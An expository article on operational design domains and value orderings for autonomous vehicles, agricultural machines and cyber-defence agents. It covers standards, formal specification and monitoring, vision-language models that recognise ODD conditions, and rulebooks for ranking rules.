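# Operational design domains for autonomous systems and the specification of value orderings

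## What an operational design domain is and what it leaves out

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which an autonomous system is designed to work safely. The term comes from road vehicles. A carmaker might build a feature that drives by itself only on motorways, in slow traffic and dry weather, and those conditions are the feature's ODD. Engineers use the ODD to choose their tests, regulators refer to it when they approve vehicles, and the system has to detect when it is about to leave its ODD.

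An ODD specifies where and when a system may act, but not what it should do when two of its goals conflict, for example when a car can let an ambulance past only by crossing a solid line. For that, a designer needs a value ordering, a ranking of goals or rules that determines which one takes priority when the system cannot meet them all. Most worked examples of ODDs and value orderings come from road traffic and shipping.

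### The definition, and who acts when the domain ends

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, reproduces the wording of the June 2018 edition. That edition defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. The conditions can concern the environment, geography or time of day, and can require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent.

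The word "feature" in that definition means that an ODD belongs to a single function of the car, so one car can have several ODDs. The word "designed" means that an ODD states what the engineers intended, so a car that drives badly in the listed conditions is still inside its ODD.

An online version of the ISO 14812 vocabulary illustrates the term *operational design domain* (ODD) with a feature that drives only on controlled-access motorways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather, and where the road is in good repair, with clear lane markings and no construction. If the traffic speeds up, a storm arrives, or the car reaches roadworks, it leaves its ODD while still on the motorway. An ODD can therefore include traffic, weather and road condition as well as location. A simpler vehicle does not always have a simpler domain. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle testing, gives the examples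 of slow shuttles whose ODD includes pedestrians and cyclists on fixed urban routes, and a motorway system that works only on dry, divided roads.

Who has to act at the boundary depends on the level of automation. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), technically equivalent to the 2021 edition of J3016, defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At levels 1 and 2 a human driver does part of the driving and supervises the rest, so the driver keeps driving. At level 3 the system does all the driving inside its ODD, but a person must stay ready to take over. When the system reaches the end of its domain, as a traffic-jam feature does when the jam clears, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At level 4 the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition",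 a stable stop, without human help. Level 5 systems have no ODD limits.

These levels assign duties and do not describe behavior, so a driver who ignores the road at level 1 still has the driver's role. The duties have legal weight. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance and is available on EUR-Lex, allows only systems at levels 3 to 5 to let a driver disengage from driving, on the grounds that only these systems, by definition, can manage every situation reasonably expected within their ODD. That is a demanding requirement, and it matters for the robotaxis discussed below.

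### ISO 34503 and the regulators' interest in the domain

*Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a shared hierarchy of attributes and a format for writing ODD definitions, so that ODDs from different manufacturers can be compared. The hierarchy has three branches: scenery (zones, lanes, junctions and road surfaces), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). A definition can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. The format also calls for objective boundaries, which a formal model of the domain needs.

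A city council can use this vocabulary to state what it wants to buy, and a manufacturer to state what its vehicle can do. ISO calls the real conditions at the place of deployment the "target operational domain". Where these conditions go beyond the ODD, the manufacturer needs extra measures against the added risk. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that can occur there.

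The standard leaves out test procedures and the monitoring of ODD attributes. It also deliberately leaves out behaviour. ISO distinguishes an ODD, which holds the conditions, from a scenario, which describes how other road users behave and may define how the automated vehicle should respond. The introduction mentions mobility and comfort as goals of a vehicle, but none of the three branches has a place for ranking them. This division seems reasonable, as long as someone specifies the behaviour and the ranking elsewhere.

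Regulators like the ODD because it makes the question of safety manageable. Nobody can show that a car drives safely everywhere, so safety guidance from the University of York replaces that claim with three narrower ones: the vehicle operates safely within defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or returns control to a human. If the evidence is too weak, the developer can restrict the conditions further and try again.

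EU law on automated valet parking covers the ODD in detail but priorities only briefly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes it possible to approve such vehicles in unlimited numbers, where earlier rules capped each type at 1,500 registrations a year. In return, it ties nearly everything to the ODD. The manufacturer sets a top speed to suit the particular parking area, never above 30 km/h, and selects test scenarios from the ODD. The conditions for switching the feature on and off must also match the ODD. A car that appears to have left its ODD only because of a positioning error may continue once its location is confirmed. The regulation also requires the feature to avoid harm to safety and traffic flow, and to limit environmental impact by planning efficient routes. Avoiding collisions is plainly meant to come first, but the regulation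 doesn't rank traffic flow against environmental impact. That hardly matters at walking pace in a car park, but it would on a city street.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) describes two votes on identical rules, one under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals and one under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The United States, China and Canada voted in favour under the 1998 agreement.

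Neither vote brought the rules into force immediately. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to the text, draft Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect under that agreement, probably in late January 2027. That is later than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted, which was in about a month. Under the 1998 agreement, each country still has to decide how much to write into its own law, as the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explained in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

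According to *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, a system must safely perform the full driving task within its defined ODD, including during critical situations and failures. It must also obey traffic rules and avoid collisions. Its performance is judged against that of a competent human driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT, adds that the rules separate features that rely on a human to take over from features that do not.

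A manufacturer shows that it has met this duty mostly by argument and evidence. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. Such an argument is only as clear as the ODD it refers to, and the UN rules do not yet have a common vocabulary for describing one, though ISO 34503 is the obvious candidate. ADS IWG's *Activities for 2026 and beyond*, a list from the working group behind the rules, includes a taxonomy for ODD descriptions among the matters that the first versions do not address.

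An ODD does not define traffic behaviour, so two cities can have the same ODD and require different driving. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, pointed out this omission in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). It proposed correcting a passage in the official guidance on moving a system into new areas, which had treated traffic behaviour as though the ODD covered it. Under a later draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer can leave the ODD unchanged if the new area fits it, but must amend the safety case if the traffic laws or behaviour there differ from those the system has been shown to handle.

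### Robotaxis in front of ambulances

Texas tightened its rules for robotaxis in the same month. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), from EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, reports that new regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets after robotaxis blocked first responders. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that, also in Texas, a Waymo car tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way in March and another drove into flood water in April.

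Other authorities had the same worry about emergency crews. In July NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KPRC AM 950's short radio item *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). By October NHTSA (2026) had listed interactions with emergency responders as a possible chapter of planned guidance. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that California chose fines, which apply when a vehicle blocks responders for more than 30 minutes.

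The flood and the blocked ambulance look like different kinds of problem. Deep water on a road is a condition that a developer can exclude from the ODD, and the remaining difficulty is to detect it in time. An ambulance that needs to get through on an ordinary dry street is harder to exclude. The road, the weather and the traffic may all be permitted, and emergency vehicles are surely to be expected in a city. A robotaxi designed to stop whenever it is unsure might stop across the exit of a fire station. It could satisfy every condition in its ODD and still put caution ahead of letting the fire engine out.

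It is not known whether anything like this happened in Texas. Finding out would require each vehicle's ODD definition, a record of the conditions at the scene, and evidence of whether the system was still driving normally or had already broken down. The cars may have been inside their domain with the wrong priorities, but they may equally have left it or failed. The incidents therefore illustrate the gap but don't prove that it caused the blockages.

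Developers probably can't avoid ranking values by excluding emergency scenes from the ODD. The ISO and SAE taxonomy allows a level 4 vehicle to reach its minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path of travel. If the ambulance needs that path, leaving the domain causes the obstruction. Somebody still has to decide whether a quick stop matters more than a clear road.

### How to write a ranking down

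Take four goals for a robotaxi:

- C: hit nobody.
- E: let emergency vehicles through.
- L: obey the lane markings.
- T: arrive on time.

Throughout, a ≻ b means a is better than b. When a and b are goals, a takes priority if the car cannot satisfy both.

A total order ranks every pair of goals, for example C ≻ E ≻ L ≻ T. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car, and the car can make room only by crossing a solid line onto an empty shoulder. Under this order it crosses, because E ≻ L. Under C ≻ L ≻ E ≻ T, the same car on the same road stays in its lane. Four goals have 24 total orders. The demand for safety presumably rules out any order that doesn't put C first, but six remain, and the ODD definition is the same for all six.

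Often the designers cannot agree on how to rank every pair of values, or have no grounds for ranking some of them. A partial order lets them leave those pairs unranked. They might commit to C ≻ E ≻ T and C ≻ L ≻ T without ranking E against L. E and L are then incomparable, meaning that neither is above the other and they are not equal.

A preorder may leave gaps too, and it also allows ties between different goals. The formal definition starts from a relation a ≽ b, "a is at least as good as b". In a preorder every item is at least as good as itself, and the relation carries over: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c. From this one relation we get every case:

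- a ≻ b when a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not.
- a ~ b, a tie, when both hold.
- a and b are incomparable when neither holds.

A partial order is a preorder without ties between different items, and a total order is a partial order without incomparable pairs.

| Ranking | E against L | Should the car cross the line for the ambulance? |
|---|---|---|
| C ≻ E ≻ L ≻ T | E is better | Yes |
| C ≻ E ≻ T and C ≻ L ≻ T | Incomparable | The ranking gives no answer |
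| C ≻ E ~ L ≻ T | Tied | Either choice is acceptable |

People easily confuse the last two rows because in both, neither goal ranks above the other. A tie is a judgement that two goals rank equally, so it can help rank other pairs. If E ~ L and L ≻ T, then E ≻ T. If E and L are incomparable, L ≻ T implies nothing about E and T, and the designers have to rank that pair separately. A system can break a tie by tossing a coin, but tossing a coin between incomparable goals makes a choice that nobody has authorised. For those goals, the system might need a further rule for choosing, or it might have to pass the decision to a person.

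So a designer has three questions to answer: where the system may act, what it puts first there, and when it must hand over.

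## Writing the domain as a formal specification and checking it in operation

Engineers have made the most progress on the question of where a system may act. A self-driving car has to keep checking that it is still inside its ODD. Its computer can't check this against a description in English, so someone has to turn the description into a test that returns true or false.

### Shakeri's model

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE defines an ODD without explaining what an "operating condition" is or how an ODD relates to the wider world. He defines that world first, then defines the ODD as a part of it.

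The model is built from attributes. Each attribute has a data type, which is the set of values it can take. His example needs three:

- Road type: motorway, regional or rural.
- Pedestrian present: true or false.
- Speed: a real number, in km/h.

At any given time and place, each attribute has one value. The operational domain is the Cartesian product of the data types, meaning every possible combination of one value from each:

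OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Road type and pedestrians alone give 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, such as (motorway, false). Adding speed makes the domain infinite, because speed can take any real value. Shakeri points out that the lists of attributes in ISO 34503 and similar standards describe this whole domain. He thinks "ODD taxonomy" is the wrong name for them, because an ODD is the part of the domain that suits one vehicle.

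An engineer specifies the ODD with statements that each compare one attribute with one fixed value, using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. Order comparisons such as "greater than" don't make sense for some attributes, such as road type. A specification is a single statement, the negation of a specification, or two specifications joined by "and". The ODD is the set of all points in the operational domain for which the specification is true.

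Shakeri's example is a system for motorways without pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h. He writes it as three statements:

- S₁: road type = motorway
- S₂: pedestrian present = false
- S₃: speed < 60 km/h

The specification is S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃, where ∧ means "and". A car driving at 50 km/h on an empty motorway is at the point (motorway, false, 50). All three statements are true, so the car is inside its ODD. If a pedestrian is on the hard shoulder, the point becomes (motorway, true, 50). S₂ is then false, which makes the whole specification false, so the car is outside its ODD even though its road type and speed are still permitted.

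Shakeri lists conditional statements as future work, but his grammar can already express simple ones using "and" and "not". The rule "in heavy fog, drive no faster than 40 km/h" becomes "not (heavy fog and speed above 40 km/h)". "A or B" can likewise be written as "not (not A and not B)". The grammar cannot express a rule that compares two attributes, such as one requiring the car to be able to stop within the distance it can see, because the right-hand side of a statement is always a fixed value.

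The example also shows how a boundary can change when English is translated into a formula. The English version lets the system drive "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed strictly below 60, so a car doing exactly 60 is inside its ODD under the first and outside it under the second. This hardly matters on the road, but it matters more to a test engineer, who will want to test right at the limit and has two conflicting definitions of it.

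The condition about pedestrians changed more seriously. The English version limits the system to motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", while the formula requires that no pedestrian be present. If someone climbs over the barrier, the law still bars pedestrians from that road, so under the English version the car remains inside its ODD and the manufacturer has to show that it can cope with the trespasser. Under the formula, the car has left its ODD and only has to detect this and get out of the situation safely. Whoever formalises a domain has to choose between readings like these, and may not notice that they are making a choice.

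### What a specification leaves out

Shakeri's specification contains no statement about rain, so the formula has the same truth value in a downpour as in sunshine, and all kinds of rain are inside the ODD. He calls this the permissive assumption, under which the ODD includes any condition the specification does not cover. Under the restrictive alternative, everything is outside the ODD unless the specification expressly includes it.

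A permissive default can include conditions that nobody thought about. ASAM's concept paper for its ODD language, OpenODD, gives lane width as an example. If a permissive ODD leaves out a limit on lane width by oversight, it would imply that a car of ordinary size was designed for lanes 1.5 metres wide. The concept paper recommends considering the restrictive mode for the domain as a whole, and says the permissive mode can be useful for very wide domains.

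Taken literally, the restrictive default makes every ODD empty. Every real situation has some lane width and some amount of rain, even if the amount is zero, so forbidding all values of an unmentioned attribute rules out every situation. One of the draft syntaxes in ASAM's paper avoids this by requiring any attribute the author leaves out to stay at a default value, which for rain would sensibly be "none". This works for things that can be absent, but a lane always has a width, so ASAM advises authors to define numerical attributes separately. An author who forgets a harmless attribute may needlessly prevent the car from driving, but that usually comes to light in testing, whereas an overlooked permission may not come to light until something goes wrong.

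Neither default does much about conditions missing from the list of attributes. If the taxonomy has no attribute for a sinkhole, the computer has no value to compare, and its test passes in either mode. ASAM quotes an argument from MUSICC, a project to build a catalogue of test scenarios, that a restrictive definition at least makes it clear that such conditions are outside the ODD, since nobody can have designed the car for something unforeseen. This may settle a dispute about responsibility after a crash, but it doesn't help the car recognize that it has left the ODD.

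### Languages for people and for computers

ISO 34503 is meant mainly for human readers. ASAM describes the standard's definition format as one for regulators and others who don't write code. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) argue that standards of this kind are hard to connect to automated test tools because they typically rely on natural language and offer no standard way to exchange definitions.

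In 2021 Irvine, Schwalb and colleagues tried to serve both audiences with a two-level language. As Shakeri describes it, Irvine's half is structured natural language that regulators and designers can read, and Schwalb's half moves towards a formal version that a program can execute. The meaning of the formal version is based on SQL, the standard language for querying databases, according to *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025). ASAM's concept paper explains the same idea for one of its own draft syntaxes, using an imaginary table with one row for every possible situation. The ODD specification is the condition in a query on that table, and the rows the query returns are the ODD, equivalent to Shakeri's set of points.

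The concept paper tries out two syntaxes side by side. The rule that motorways are suitable only when it isn't raining looks like this, slightly shortened, in one and then the other:

```
keep(road_type == motorway => weather.rain == none)
SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain
```

The arrow means "implies". Both lines have the same meaning, and most people would probably rather read the second.

The two syntaxes also disagree about boundary values. One example limits speed in heavy rain. The first syntax allows 0 to 60 km/h including 60, and the second allows only speeds below 60. Another example is meant to allow up to 80 km/h normally and up to 40 in heavy fog. The first syntax excludes 80 and the second includes it. The second version also contains a line that, as written, rules out low speeds in heavy fog as well as high ones, so the car could not drive in heavy fog at all. These are errors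 in a working draft, and nobody built a car from it. But the people who made them were designing the language, so ordinary users are unlikely to do better without tools that catch such errors.

ASAM (2025) released the finished standard, OpenODD 1.0.0, on 3 April 2025, and it is still the current version. It defines a data model that is independent of file format. Users can write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values), in a spreadsheet, or in OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's language for test scenarios, and translate between them. The model also covers the whole operational domain, the target domain where a customer wants to use the vehicle, and current conditions. Volkswagen is among the standard's users. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports a talk by a Volkswagen engineer on putting OpenODD into practice at MOIA America, the group's affiliate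 for autonomous mobility.

In a YAML notation like the one Rafie and colleagues use, which is close to OpenODD's but not yet fully aligned with it, Shakeri's example might look like this:

```
motorway_feature:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: motorway
    pedestrian_present: false
    speed: <= 60 km/h
```

The limit here includes 60, as the English sentence does.

### Checking a specification before anyone drives

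A computer can find some mistakes in a specification before the specification runs in a car. Rafie and colleagues built a tool that translates YAML into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values making all the formulas true. Z3 reports the formulas as satisfiable if it finds such values and unsatisfiable if none exist.

This allows two checks. An engineer can submit the ODD alone to check whether it is consistent. If no values satisfy it, the ODD is empty because its requirements contradict each other, for instance by requiring a speed both above 60 and below 50. The engineer can also submit the ODD with a description of a particular situation to check whether the situation lies inside it.

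The worked example is a parking assistant that supports spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve. It excludes cases in which the surface has a puddle or snow and the location is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The test situation is a snowy 13-metre space on the shoulder of a curve. The space meets the length and curve conditions, but the exclusion applies, so Z3 finds the formulas unsatisfiable. Snow alone would not have failed the test, because the exclusion requires both a bad surface and a bad location. The designers may have intended this, but a solver checks only the formulas as written and cannot detect a misplaced "and".

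Rafie and colleagues also checked 145 small translations against the output they expected, and timed the tool on batches of 10 to 5,000 situations, using one ODD with six variables and another with a thousand. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. This suggests that engineers can use the tool to check large collections of recorded drives, but it does not show how quickly the tool would react on board a moving car.

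Skoglund and colleagues target simpler errors. They put the ISO 34503 taxonomy into Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, as a template in which each attribute has a type and, where useful, a permitted range and a default. In their example, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and any speed limit must stay within a global maximum of 30. The direction of travel has no default, so an author who forgets to choose between right-hand and left-hand traffic gets an error message. Their ODDs are restrictive, and the defaults keep the work manageable because authors fill in only what differs. An author may leave a default in place without reading it, so they recommend setting the safety-critical attributes explicitly.

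Once an ODD is a set, engineers can also combine and compare ODDs, with some care. ASAM's concept paper combines a highway ODD (up to 130 km/h, sunshine only) with an urban one (up to 50 km/h, sunshine or rain). Merging them attribute by attribute would allow 130 km/h on a wet highway, which neither ODD allowed. The correct union allows rain only on urban roads and keeps the 50 km/h limit there.

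A city can likewise compare its own conditions with a vehicle's ODD. In ASAM's example, the city has dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, and the vehicle can't handle any of them, so its automated mode has to stay off there. The city also expects traffic at up to 60 km/h, while the vehicle's own top speed is 50 km/h. ASAM explains that these figures don't conflict, because a slow car may be able to cope with faster traffic around it. A program that compared the two "speed" entries would wrongly report a mismatch.

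### Monitoring

On the road, the car uses its sensors to assign values to the attributes. Shakeri calls the resulting point the current operational domain, or COD. Monitoring tests whether the car is inside its ODD (COD ∈ ODD), which is true exactly when the measured values satisfy the specification. If the test fails, the system has to start a handover or a minimal risk manoeuvre. ASAM requires a yes or no answer for every situation, even when conditions are unclear.

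The logic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in the measurements. Suppose the limit is 60 km/h and the speed reading is accurate to within 2 km/h. A reading of 59 could then mean a true speed anywhere from 57 to 61, so the test can pass while the car is outside its ODD. To guarantee that the car is within the limit, the monitor has to enforce 58 instead, which rules out some speeds the ODD allows. True-or-false attributes have no such margin to subtract. A detector either reports a pedestrian or doesn't, and its designers have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. Shakeri leaves measurement error as an open problem, along with basic questions such as whether a monitor should treat an object on the road as a point or give it a radius.

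Attributes that the car doesn't measure are a worse problem. Shakeri gives the example of smoke. A car may have no smoke detector because its sensors work equally well in smoke, or because nobody thought to fit one. In either case, the ODD specification may not mention smoke, so it doesn't show whether smoke is irrelevant or the car just can't detect it. Under the permissive assumption, the car is allowed to drive into smoke either way.

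A missing reading can go unnoticed even when the specification covers the attribute. If the surface reading is missing in the parking example, Z3 can fill in a dry surface and report success, because it looks for any values that satisfy the formulas. To check whether any value of the missing attribute could put the car outside its ODD, an engineer gives the solver the known readings together with the *negation* of the ODD specification. If the solver finds no solution, the car is inside its ODD whatever the surface is like. If it finds one, the car might be outside, and the designers have to decide what it should do when its status is uncertain.

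The test covers a single moment, but some conditions come and go. A car travelling at about 60 km/h could cross the limit repeatedly, and it would be absurd to hand over control each time. A few seconds of spray from a lorry shouldn't count as heavy rain either. One fix is a grace period, so that the car counts as outside its domain only after a condition has failed for, say, five seconds. Five seconds is harmless for drizzle but far too long for a pedestrian, so each attribute would need its own grace period. Shakeri leaves such intervals to later work. Rafie and colleagues mention that Sun and colleagues (2021) wrote safety contracts for driving in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for expressing conditions that must hold over a stretch of time.

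A test on current conditions also detects an exit only after it has happened. Shakeri's notation can describe conditions at a place the car hasn't reached yet, and one of his drawings shows a car approaching a pedestrian zone, but his definition of monitoring covers only current conditions at the car's location. A map can give the car some advance warning. In NDS.Live, a map specification from the NDS Association, a server evaluates the relevant attributes using data from the infrastructure and the fleet, with human supervision where necessary. It then marks individual roads and lanes as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED, and the car evaluates these marks. The car could then plan a route around a flooded street well before reaching it, if the server had received data about the flood.

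### Recognising conditions with vision-language models

No instrument as simple as a speedometer can detect worn lane markings, a half-hidden sign or slush on the road, so a car has to recognise them in camera images. Training a separate detector for every such condition takes a great deal of work. Vision-language models, general AI models that accept both images and text, might avoid that work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from Volkswagen and several research institutes, tests whether such models can recognise ODD conditions without any special training.

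They collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 concepts. Of these, 96 concern scenery, 55 road markings, 27 traffic signs and 12 weather, and the other 42 are "trigger conditions" such as signs that are hard to read. The team left out pedestrians and vehicles, for which good detectors already exist. Most of the pictures show daytime scenes, and the team chose each one to show its concept clearly. Each picture is labeled only with its main concept, so the study could measure recall (the share of pictures in which a model named the right concept) but not how often a model reported things that weren't there.

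GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. It was 0.40 when the model received all the concepts in one flat list. Splitting the task among five "experts", one for each group of concepts, raised recall to 0.59. Adding detailed reasoning steps for each expert raised it to 0.73, but required about 24,000 tokens of instructions per image instead of 1,400. Asking the model to re-examine its own answers lowered recall to 0.36, and asking it to identify the type of street first lowered it to 0.22. Ünal and colleagues attribute these drops to early mistakes that carry over into later steps.

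They then compared four models using the best instructions. They also ran the models on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes with fewer, more familiar kinds of object. Its annotations let them measure precision, the share of reported objects that are really there.

| Model | Recall, 232 concepts | Recall, weather only | Recall, Mapillary | Precision, Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
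| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the conditions in pictures chosen to show them clearly. Ünal and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for a model to serve as a car's only ODD sensor, but they see a use for such models away from the road, for example in auditing a route before anyone drives it, where people can catch the errors. At a precision of 0.71, nearly three in ten of the reported objects aren't there, and these false alarms can trigger unnecessary stops, which are dangerous in dense traffic.

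The small differences between models deserve less weight. GPT-4o's lead over Gemini on weather is only about four pictures out of 120. The team also chose the instructions by testing them with GPT-4o on the same photographs it later used for the comparison. This could have favored GPT-4o, although Gemini did just as well with instructions that nobody had tuned for it. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would very likely score higher. It is hard to guess how much higher they would score on rare markings and subtle surface damage, because those were the hard cases and the least likely to appear in training data.

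### Farm machines

A tractor changes its operating conditions as it works a field. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) adapts OpenODD to account for this. Farm machines also differ from cars in shape and speed. A towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide, but a machine moving at 20 km/h or less can stop within a short distance.

Their main addition is a category for the agricultural process, alongside scenery, environment and moving objects. It contains "condition-dependent variables", each with a starting attribute, a trigger and an end attribute. For example, a passing cutter bar changes the crop height from 70 cm to 20 cm, and a passing cultivator turns a stubble field into a cultivated field. In Shakeri's terms, the value of an attribute at a given place now depends on what the machine has done there.

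They also mix the two defaults. The ODD as a whole is restrictive, so anything it doesn't mention is outside. Once it mentions an attribute, everything under that attribute is inside until the author narrows it. For example, "tractor" admits all tractors until the author narrows it to "green tractors under 200 kW". This seems a sensible compromise, because authors don't have to list every tractor and can't admit a whole category without mentioning it. A broad attribute can still admit things they didn't intend, so they have to keep testing their attributes against examples.

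Felske and colleagues write short scenarios for a hypothetical autonomous tractor that cultivates stubble fields anywhere in Europe, and compare them with its operational design domain. A scenario in the Austrian foothills leads them to limit the slope to 10%, and a snowy one leads them to exclude snow-covered and frozen ground. Later they narrow the region from Europe to Germany, because collecting data on all European conditions would be too much work. They also exclude visibility below 50 metres.

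One of their exclusions shows a limit of the whole approach. They exclude people two metres or taller because the imagined detection software might mistake a very tall person, half hidden behind crop residue, for a tree. But a tall person can still walk into the field, and the monitor would then have to recognise what the software can't. The tractor would carry on, with every measured condition apparently in order. An exclusion protects people only if the machine can detect the excluded condition or somebody else, perhaps the farmer with a fence, prevents it.

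The wheat-harvesting example also sets maximum values for grain moisture and relative humidity, because damp grain isn't fit to harvest. Driving the combine in those conditions would be pointless but not unsafe. A farm ODD can therefore include conditions for doing the job well, and nothing in the table separates these from the limits that protect people.

### Software agents in cyber defence

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, take the idea off the road altogether. They consider AI agents that defend a company's computer network and can isolate machines or lock accounts without waiting for a person. Weather and lanes are no use here, so their version of an ODD is built from four other sets:

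ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A contains the types of asset, such as servers and user identities. T contains time windows, such as normal operation or a maintenance period. D contains levels of data sensitivity, and P contains the responses the agent may make. In the paper's example, a company lets its agent observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate single machines, but not revoke credentials across the whole organisation.

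The product has the same form as Shakeri's. The important change is P, which includes the agent's own actions in the domain, whereas a road ODD deliberately leaves behaviour out. Checking whether a point lies in the domain therefore shows whether the agent may take a given action on a given machine at a given time, which is narrower than whether it may operate there at all. This is probably the right check for a network defender, because it is always operating in the network and the danger comes from its actions.

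Kang and colleagues also let the boundary move by adding a test on the context. If there are strong signs of ransomware and a fresh check confirms that the system's own software is genuine, the agent may temporarily isolate a production machine that is normally off limits. This makes the domain more useful in an emergency, but an attacker who can fake the context can widen the agent's powers. Kang and colleagues do treat the attacker as a main difference from driving, where hazards such as rain are not deliberate, and warn that the logs and safeguards may come under attack.

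Kang and colleagues illustrate the framework with two invented incidents. In one, an agent sees a mass renaming of files, takes it for ransomware and cuts off a server. The renaming was an approved data migration, and a customer-facing service goes down. They judge the action to have been outside the ODD because the agent had no information about the migration window. That verdict depends on their example's restrictive default, which requires the agent to fall back to advising a human when information about planned changes is missing or out of date. Under Shakeri's permissive assumption, an ODD that didn't mention migrations would have allowed the same action.

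In the other incident, clocks drift apart after maintenance and many one-time passcodes fail at once. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack and locks out legitimate users across the organisation. Kang and colleagues would remove that power from the agent by default and leave it milder measures, such as limiting login rates or asking users for further proof of identity.

Even with actions written into it, this ODD needs a separate value ordering for choosing between them. It may permit the agent both to slow a suspicious server's traffic and to isolate the server. Isolation would be more likely to stop an attack, but it would also cut off the customers who depend on that server.

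## Ranking rules by priority: rulebooks

A designer who decides that emergency vehicles take priority over lane markings has ranked two goals. But a car's software has to choose between whole manoeuvres, and one manoeuvre may do slightly badly on three goals while another does very badly on one. The software therefore needs a way to turn a ranking of goals into a ranking of manoeuvres. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed rulebooks for this purpose in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts maker Aptiv, and used rulebooks to specify how its cars should drive.

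### Outcomes and scores

A rulebook compares outcomes. An outcome is everything that happens in a stretch of traffic, including what other road users do. A rule is a function r that gives each outcome x a score r(x), which is zero if x fully complies with the rule and rises as the violation gets worse. A rule can express a law, but it can also measure comfort or route length. Engineers can write the function by hand or learn it from data.

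In a rulebook, no outcome counts as infeasible. Censi and colleagues reason that sometimes every available outcome is catastrophic, and the car still has to pick the least catastrophic one. The alternative is to treat rules as hard constraints, as Z3 does with an ODD specification. If no manoeuvre satisfies them all, Z3 correctly returns "unsatisfiable", but that doesn't help a car that is about to crash choose a manoeuvre.

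Hard constraints cause trouble in calmer situations too. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, repeats the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a tree branch blocking the lane. If nothing is coming the other way, a reasonable driver crosses the double yellow line to get round it. A car that may never break the law waits until somebody clears the branch. Engineers could add an exception for branches to the rule about lines, then another for stalled vehicles, and so on. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a framework with such explicit exceptions, but also points out that a hierarchy of rules produces exceptions by itself. When two rules conflict, the higher one prevails, which in effect creates an exception to the lower one.

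Since a rulebook expects cars to break rules sometimes, the scores have to distinguish bad violations from mild ones. Take a speed limit of 45 km/h. The simplest score is 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Once the car has to exceed the limit for some good reason, this score gives it no reason to slow down again, because the score is already 1 and can't get worse. Censi and colleagues recommend counting the time spent over the limit instead. They also offer a version that multiplies this time by the highest excess speed. Suppose a car can get out of a dangerous spot in two ways:

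| Score | 6 seconds over the limit, peaking at 50 km/h | 4 seconds over the limit, peaking at 60 km/h | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 | Tied |
| Time over the limit | 6 | 4 | The second |
| Time × highest excess | 30 | 60 | The first |

Both graded scores are reasonable, but they give different results, so ranking "obey the speed limit" highly does not by itself determine how the car will drive.

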